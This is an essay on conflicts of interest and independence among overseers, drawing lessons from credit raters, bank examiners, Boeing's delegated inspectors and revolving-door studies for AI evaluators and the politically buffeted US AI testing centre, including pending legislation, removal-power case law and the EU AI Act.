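Credit rating agencies once made their money by selling investors their opinions on which companies would repay their debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please its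 customers.

However, a higher rating can also be a more accurate one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The companies that paid the highest fees may also have had the most information to share, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found does not settle whether fees biased the ratings.

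Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one credit rating agency, which makes the difference they found harder to explain by better information. Both teams assessed collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that did much damage in the 2008 crisis. The team that monitored ratings after issue judged these products more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

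An evaluator on good terms with an AI developer may write a report that is better informed but too kind. Readers would find it hard to tell how much of a favourable finding came from better information and how much from goodwill.

Changing who pays does not necessarily remove the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors tend to favour those investors' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

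### Bank supervisors who take turns

Public officials can also be lenient, even though they do not compete for clients in the same way. Many American banks are chartered by a state. Under an arrangement Congress authorised in 1994 to reduce red tape, state and federal supervisors take turns examining these banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed, so a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient examiner. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

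*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. In a 2013 draft, which covers ratings from 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of the harsher ones. State supervisors made more of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

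The wider the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings, the more likely the bank was to end up in severe distress. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood. This suggests that state supervisors were too lenient and delayed repairs, rather than that federal supervisors were too harsh, although the researchers admit that the finding does not prove cause and effect.

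Concern for the local economy was the best explanation found for the leniency. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its supervisors were about 50 percent more lenient relative to the federal ones. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were stricter. Fees may also have played a part. Banks pay their state supervisor fees in proportion to their size, while federal agencies do not charge for these examinations, and state supervisors were especially lenient with large banks. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so the fees may not be the reason.

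The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in finance. Using CVs from a networking website, they calculated how many examiners in each state later moved to the financial industry. The more lenient states had fewer such moves, perhaps because their examiners were less skilled. But this test compares whole states, so it could easily miss an examiner who was lenient with one bank before joining it.

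The January 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* suggested that capture could explain some of the differences, and state supervisors objected strongly. In a reply that March, their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, called the suggestion insulting and said there was no evidence for it (CSBS, 2012). The association also pointed out that state and federal examiners share their findings and often attend the same meetings, particularly before a downgrade, and it rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be the right one.

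The objection about coordination is weak, since two agencies that consult each other should give more similar ratings. The objection about harshness is stronger, and the link with later distress only partly answers it. The 2014 article reports no support for self-interest as a reason for the state supervisors' leniency, so it gives little reason to think they were captured.

An examiner can therefore be too lenient without hoping for personal gain. If a ministry wants more AI investment, staff at its AI testing centre could come to want it too and give a favoured domestic company the benefit of the doubt, much as state examiners did with local banks in hard times.

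### Working for the people you reviewed

Officials and analysts often take jobs in the industry they used to check, a practice known as the revolving door. Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of such a job makes them less critical. But Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former congressman, as saying that expecting someone to criticise a company and then hope for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature".

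Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. They found no evidence that the analysts inflated their ratings of other companies. Patent examiners seem to behave similarly. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

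Other studies suggest that the prospect of a better job makes people work harder. In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) linked individual analysts' careers to their ratings of securitised products and found that investment banks hired the more accurate analysts more often, which gave analysts who wanted to join a bank a reason to rate accurately. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the American securities regulator and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, although there were some signs of favours among lawyers based in Washington.

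In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, three of the researchers from the bank supervision study, report that more people both joined and left bank regulators when enforcement was intense. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, we would expect fewer of them to find private work at such times. In a summary for Liberty Street Economics (2015), they prefer the explanation of "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules. This could also bias regulators, since one who hopes to be hired for this knowledge gains if the rules are complicated.

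These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish an analyst's general career prospects from a particular job. Analysts benefit from a reputation for accuracy when any of thirty banks might hire them, but once they are talking to a single bank, they benefit from pleasing it. Kempf's data fit this explanation. On average, analysts were no less accurate about their future employers, but according to ProMarket, their ratings of those employers became less accurate in their last year at Moody's.

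This is less reassuring for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that pleasing the industry is almost the same as pleasing a future employer.

An oversight body can guard against the risk without banning reviewers from moving to developers. It could require reviewers to declare when they start talking to a developer about a job, and to stop working on its models from that day. When a reviewer leaves for a developer, a colleague could recheck the reviewer's last year of work on that developer's models. Congress imposed a similar duty on rating agencies after the 2008 crisis. When a company hires one of an agency's analysts, the agency must review the analyst's recent ratings of that company. A ban of several years would be stronger but would probably put off good candidates. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that bank regulators were already having trouble keeping their more educated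 staff.

### Bias without dishonesty

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were inventing numbers, but a reviewer who would never do that may still read ambiguous evidence in a client's favour. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm each judged several ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30 percent more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. None had a real client or stood to earn anything, so actual relationships may produce a stronger bias.

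Bias also depends on when people learn whose side they are on. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Students playing the injured man predicted much higher awards than those playing the defendant, even though they were paid for accurate predictions. The gap was less than half as large when students read the evidence before learning their roles.

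Telling readers about a conflict of interest may not help much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the conflict, but not enough.

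Bazerman and his colleagues believed that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat experiment shows that better incentives can still make auditors much more honest, since the same firms improved under new rules. But a chimney reading leaves little room for interpretation. A reviewer deciding whether an AI model meant to deceive its testers has to interpret the evidence, much as an accountant does with unclear accounts, and a bonus for accuracy is hard to calculate when nobody knows the right answer.

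### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has gone further than letting companies choose an auditor, by authorising some of a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. Boeing paid them, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, from September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of fault and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.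 The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but found no sign that they had told the agency.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the employees who represented the FAA, 39 percent said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had two jobs with conflicting aims, and Boeing controlled their pay and promotion in both.

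Delegation was only one cause of the disaster. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Flying has become much safer over the decades in which the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

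Congress kept the system but changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each of these employees individually, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel that reported in 2024 thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them, because managers could still affect these employees' salaries and layoff rankings.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. As with the bank examinations, the alternation allows the two groups' findings to be compared. If the FAA's inspectors regularly found more faults than Boeing's, the agency would have early evidence that the company's reviewers were too lenient.

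AI companies' internal safety teams resemble Boeing's representatives, but they usually have no duty to a public agency. Many members also own shares or options in the company they review, so a delayed release can reduce their wealth. An outside body that relies on these teams' results should at least repeat some of the tests itself.

### What is known about AI evaluators

Some of these pressures on AI evaluators are documented. METR admitted that needing developers' goodwill had affected how it wrote up its review of OpenAI. UK AISI briefly lost access to new American models, though at the White House's request.

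In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a well-known test of AI models made up of very hard mathematical problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch disclosed the arrangement only when OpenAI announced a record score on the test that December, and said that its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. The funding did not stop Epoch from later publishing a much lower score than OpenAI's. In April 2025 it tested the version of the model that OpenAI had released and reported about 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had announced, but noted that differences in the setup could explain the gap.

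People move in both directions between AI companies and the bodies that test their models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. These moves don't show that anyone favoured a company, and government testing centres would struggle to find staff who had never worked for a developer.

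Former employees of a developer may also risk losing money if they criticise it. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and threatened in its documents that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, the company apologised and released former staff from the agreements. An evaluator that hires people from a developer should ask whether they still hold its shares and what they have promised not to say.

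We can only infer whether such ties have made AI evaluations too favourable, because nobody has yet compared evaluators chosen by developers with evaluators assigned at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with factory auditors. The evidence from other industries makes some bias likely, and the small number of developers could make it worse. In the earlier calculation, honesty became more profitable for an auditor with 15 equal clients only when the chance of getting caught exceeded one in 15. The chance would have to exceed one in five for an evaluator with five equal clients, and one in two for an evaluator with two.

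Reputation, by contrast, gives evaluators a reason to report honestly. An evaluator with few clients and many readers could lose its good name over a single bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not produced reliably honest reporting without regulation.

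Six AI companies agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord, but nothing in the Accord stops a company from choosing and paying its own. These auditors will therefore start in much the same position as Gujarat's old ones. A pooled fund or an insurer could pay them instead, but somebody would still have to check their work.

Rechecking an auditor's work is in one respect easier with AI than with chimneys. Smoke changes between visits, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the first auditor tested, so a second team can run the same tests on it. The second team should not know what the first concluded. It could also read some of the transcripts with the developer's name removed, although experts will sometimes recognise a model from its style. Two honest teams may still get different results, because a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring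 out its abilities. One disagreement would therefore prove little, but if auditors hired by companies kept reporting fewer dangers than the teams that rechecked their work, the pattern would be hard to put down to chance.

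## What protects a government AI body from political control?

A government testing centre does not compete for developers' fees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors faced. But it depends on ministers, who choose its director, set its budget and can decide what it publishes. The American centre has almost no legal protection from political control. Between April and November 2026, it lost two directors. In the same period, the administration told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models and asked its officials to report informally to the White House.

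### A centre without a statute

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress passed no law to establish it, and developers voluntarily let it test their models. A new administration could therefore change almost everything about it without asking Congress.

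In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he wanted it to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The centre kept its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This meant it had to defend the interests of the same companies it was checking.

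In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. The White House removed Burns four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the removal came after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official gave a vaguer explanation, thanking Burns and saying the department had changed its mind (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

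Transformer links Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A recent job at a developer can be a good reason to keep someone from overseeing that developer, but the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and kept his post.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. In early May the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the details from its website without explanation. Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026), and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

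### What the centre stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

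ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) made too broad a claim in November when it said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists several later publications, including assessments of two Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), a joint study with UK AISI, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training.

The missing reports are on American models. Even before the June order, the only models named in NIST's list of the centre's assessments under the CAISI name were Chinese. The last joint pre-release test with Britain on the list dates from the Biden years. Publishing the flaws of foreign models but not domestic ones helps American companies, whatever the reason, and tells the American public little about the models most of them use.

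Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A report explaining how a model broke into a power company's network could help others do the same. Testers may also need classified information, such as information about weapons, to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. These are reasons to remove details from a report, but much weaker reasons to hide its conclusion. UK AISI, for example, published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model within six days of the company's announcement.

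Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August. He asked why the centre had no permanent director, why officials had blocked its reports, and why its latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). He also cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The Commerce Department had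 confirmed only that Fall resigned.

### Closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

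ABC News reported that critics of this move fear officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while supporters think working near the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The supporters have identified a real problem. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government had a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and making it independent would not protect the public any better if officials could still ignore it.

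But moving the officials is unlikely to solve this. The Information reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, two White House officials were already helping to run it during the months when it lost both directors and its evaluations made little difference.

### How UK AISI compares

UK AISI has far more money than the American centre, but published comparisons differ on how much more. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much as the centre. The ratios differ because Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the centre's total to $15 million. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which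 is 8.6 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million. The higher ratio better reflects the centre's secure funding, because a loan runs out and may have to be repaid.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, the American centre, and more influence. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems in confidence.

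UK AISI's legal position is hardly stronger. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, and in 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It is also close to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises on AI. In 2025 it took its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

Access to a country's leader therefore cannot explain why the American centre struggled. UK AISI had a large budget and a record of published work, and prime ministers from both main parties wanted it to succeed. That support helps, but a future prime minister could withdraw it as easily as Lutnick rewrote CAISI's mission. Legal protections matter most in that situation, when a government no longer wants the body it inherited.

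### The bills in Congress

The main attempt to give the American centre a legal basis is the AI Security and Innovation Act, written by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. It would change the name yet again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in a draft dated 16 June, contains few protections:

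| Protection | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Mandate in law | Yes, but it expires after five years |
| Fixed term for the director | None |
| Limits on dismissal | None |
| Right to publish | The director "may" publish evaluations |
| Parent department | Commerce, with an optional study of a move within the department |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 |
| Power over developers | None |

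The committee added several research topics, such as AI agents and the automation of AI research, but its list of changes does not include a fixed term, protection from dismissal or a duty to publish. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that House rules stopped the committee from going above $20 million. The $20 million is only permission to spend, because Congress votes on the actual money separately.

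The draft does address the centre's lack of influence. The White House would have to include the director in meetings between agencies about AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If this had been law in 2026, Fall would have had a right to join officials' debates about Mythos, although they could still have ignored him.

A larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, exists only as a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported, somewhat more than UK AISI gets. The centre would also license the private organisations that audit large developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to Transformer, the draft lost most of its chance of passing because it would override many state AI laws, which few Democrats would accept.

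Obernolte's smaller bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats take over the majority in January. Supporters may then get another chance, but the president could still veto a bill that limits his control.

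### What a mandate can protect

A mandate in law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre or changing its mission by press release. It might also help recruitment, since good candidates are wary of an office that could disappear. But it cannot make a president appoint capable people, or fill the posts at all. The law requires the United States to have a National Science Board, but President Trump dismissed all its members in April 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026).

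A fixed term gives the director a date to plan around and can run past the next election, but it does not by itself prevent dismissal. When Congress created the post of Comptroller of the Treasury in 1789, James Madison proposed a term of several years "unless sooner removed by the President". American law still often allows the president to remove officials before their terms end. FBI directors have a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey after less than four years.

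The parent department affects the orders that officials give out of public view. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which creates the same conflict between promotion and safety that led the United States and Japan to separate nuclear safety from nuclear promotion. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Energy, State or War Department. Each would bring its own difficulty. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power and has computing agreements with AI companies, while the War Department buys AI and would have good reason to keep the centre's tests secret. A separate agency would avoid these conflicts, but one with $20 million a year would have to spend some of it on the lawyers, accountants and security staff that NIST now provides.

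A right to publish would have made the most difference in 2026. Under the draft bill a director "may" publish, which leaves the decision with someone the commerce secretary can dismiss. The draft also forbids the centre to reveal information from a developer without that developer's consent. Depending on how courts read this, a company might be able to block much of an unfavourable report about its own model. No American government, federal or local, could use the information to regulate the company either. These terms encourage developers to cooperate, but the centre could learn of a serious danger and be unable to pass the evidence to anyone with the power to act.

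American inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside government departments, work under a better rule. They send regular reports to the head of the department, who must pass them to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. An AI centre could have a similar rule. After it finished an assessment, the security agencies would have 30 days to remove classified details from the public version, and Congress would receive the complete one. If the agencies removed everything, the centre would still announce that it had tested the model and whether the model had passed.

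A government could obey a duty to publish and still learn little that it disliked. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study governments that make administrative decisions with AI. In the model, fixed criteria and good records make open violations easier to spot, but they also help a later government work out what will pass review. Similarly, a hostile minister could leave a testing centre's duty to publish in place but order only tests that models are sure to pass, so the centre needs some freedom to choose its own tests.

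### Removal after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of a century, Congress protected members of many American regulatory commissions by allowing the president to remove them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

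The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that anyone else who uses it does so on the president's behalf, and that the president must therefore be free to dismiss them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive power. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC members from dismissal at will on the theory that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

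The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions like the FTC without cause. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI is one of the few official American inquiries with legal force into the 2026 break-ins, and the president can now dismiss the people in charge of it at any time. He may not do so, but a company with friends in the White House now has more reason to ask him to.

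The decision leaves some officials protected and others in doubt:

- Members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection. The Court upheld it the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the central bank's distinct history.
- Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information for legislation.
- A body that uses no executive power need not follow the rule, but the Court did not define where executive power begins.
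- The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, or the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

An AI testing centre might fit two of these descriptions. Under the draft bill, the commerce secretary would appoint its director, who would probably be an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. In older cases the Court let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers appointed by department heads. The centre would also have no power over private companies, and the Court wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Congress could therefore argue that the Constitution allows a director who only tests and reports to be protected from dismissal.

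That argument gets weaker as the centre's powers grow. If Congress let the centre stop the release of a dangerous model, the centre would clearly be enforcing the law against a company, and the president would almost certainly have to be able to remove its head at will. American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between a protected centre that can only publish and a powerful one that the president controls. They could also create both, one to establish the facts and the other to act on them.

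The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may provide the first test, because it can advise but cannot punish anyone. If its dismissed members win their paused case, Congress will have a model for protecting an AI centre, but if they lose, Congress may have to move the testers out of the executive branch.

Congress has shielded its own auditors from presidential control. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove them. An AI testing office within the GAO would be protected from the president, but not from Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which calculated the space shuttle's risks in 1989, also worked for Congress, and a new majority stopped its funding in 1995. An AI testing office would also need access to models, which developers might refuse until a congressional committee issued a subpoena.

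According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require the Senate to confirm the director, or put the centre under a commission that cannot act without a quorum or the agreement of both parties. These rules would make it harder for a president to use the centre for political ends, but they would also make the centre easier to paralyse. The privacy board, for example, went long periods without a quorum. Paralysis could be worse than political influence for a centre that may have only a few weeks to test a model.

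Procedural rules also need a remedy for violations. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without doing so. A judge found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, partly because Trump could dismiss them again with proper notice.

### What Europe requires

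The European Union's AI Act protects some AI overseers. Each member state must name at least one authority to supervise AI products on the market and one to approve the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Article 70 requires these authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money, equipment and expert staff, and report on those resources to the European Commission every two years.

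The Act is vague about how to achieve this independence. Article 70 sets no minimum term for an authority's head and does not say when a government may dismiss them. Novelli and colleagues say a country could comply by creating a new agency, giving an existing one extra duties, or setting up a team of AI specialists inside an existing regulator. They think the third option would suit Germany best because it combines technical skill with knowledge of particular industries. Their comparison deals mainly with expertise and speed, and a government could keep a good deal of control under any of the three.

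EU data protection law is much stricter. It requires "complete independence" and forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anyone. Their members serve terms of at least four years and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they can no longer do the job. When Hungary replaced its data protection office in 2012 and ended the commissioner's term early, the Commission sued, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law. The AI Act applies these stricter conditions to authorities that supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, where the government is often the user.

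The AI Office is part of the Commission and has none of these protections of its own. Novelli and colleagues note that an arm's-length agency would have left the Commission with less control over daily management. The Office also has staff whose job is to encourage European companies to develop and use AI.

EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French or German minister cannot order the AI Office to drop a case against a local company. But the Commission's own leaders can, for instance to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. A panel of independent scientists provides a partial check because it can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model, but the Commission still decides what to do. EU law therefore gives its firmest protection to the bodies that oversee police software, and much less to the Office, which oversees frontier models.

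### Does legal independence work?

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi developed a widely used index of formal independence, which he first published in 2002 and extended in *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008). It scores regulators from 0 to 1 based on the terms of the agency's head and board, its relationship with the government and parliament, its control over its money and staff, and its powers. Gilardi found that western European governments gave more independence to regulators of markets such as telecoms and electricity, where investors feared political interference. Governments that were likely to lose power to their opponents also gave regulators more independence, presumably to make their own policies harder to reverse.

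The index describes the law, not what happens in practice. Martino Maggetti (2007) compared the two for a small group of European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Actual independence also depended on how old an agency was, whether it belonged to a network of similar regulators abroad, and how many political actors could block a change to its position.

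In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. They treated turnover of agency heads as a sign of political interference. CAISSI lost two directors in three months, so it did very badly by this measure.

Low turnover can be a misleading sign of independence, however, because a minister has no reason to dismiss a loyal director. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in western Europe. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get these jobs when the agency had more formal independence. A government that cannot give a regulator orders or remove its head has a stronger motive to appoint an ally at the start. A law that protects directors from dismissal should therefore also specify how to choose them, for example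 from a shortlist drawn up by scientists outside the government.

Laws also depend on courts and customs. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence of central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation tracked the turnover of central bank governors more closely. All of these studies compare existing institutions, so they cannot rule out that a tradition of leaving experts alone explains both the legal independence and the better results. They also cover electricity regulators and central banks, whose work is far more settled than AI testing.

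The research supports legal protection as a useful but incomplete safeguard for AI bodies. Maggetti's finding about networks is also encouraging, because testing centres already work together. When UK AISI and CAISI study the same model, a minister in one country cannot bury the result without the other country's testers knowing. That would help less if both governments wanted to suppress the same finding.

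### Who controls the overseers?

Protecting an agency from politicians makes it less accountable, because voters can remove politicians but not experts. Roberts made this objection in *Slaughter*, quoting an earlier decision: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." If a president controls an agency, the public knows whom to blame for its mistakes. Roberts added that independent agencies do not escape politics, since they tend to become more obedient to Congress.

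The objection is serious for AI because an unelected director with stop authority could hold back a model that would speed up medical research, and the people it would have helped could not vote the director out. AI testers may also give catastrophic risks more weight than most voters would, because many of them entered the field out of worry about those risks.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal. On this view, elected representatives chose to keep certain decisions away from the president, and they can reverse that choice by passing another law. Independent agencies also have to answer to courts, auditors and legislative committees, so saying they answer to nobody is an exaggeration.

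Voters can also hold a president responsible only for what they know. Roberts assumes that the public can tell whether an agency has used its power well, but the public cannot do so when the White House controls an AI centre and keeps the centre's findings on American models secret. Giving the centre an independent right to publish would strengthen the accountability he describes. If the centre reported that a model could help someone attack a water system, and the president allowed its release anyway, voters would know who had made the decision.

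It seems best, then, to protect the findings and leave the decisions to elected officials. The two overlap, because choosing what to test means judging which dangers matter. An elected government has a fair claim to make some of those choices. For instance, it could tell the centre to spend more on testing for cyberattack risks and less on testing for Chinese propaganda, provided it did so openly and before the tests began. It has a much weaker claim to withhold a result because it dislikes the answer.

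## Can an AI company create a body with the power to refuse it?

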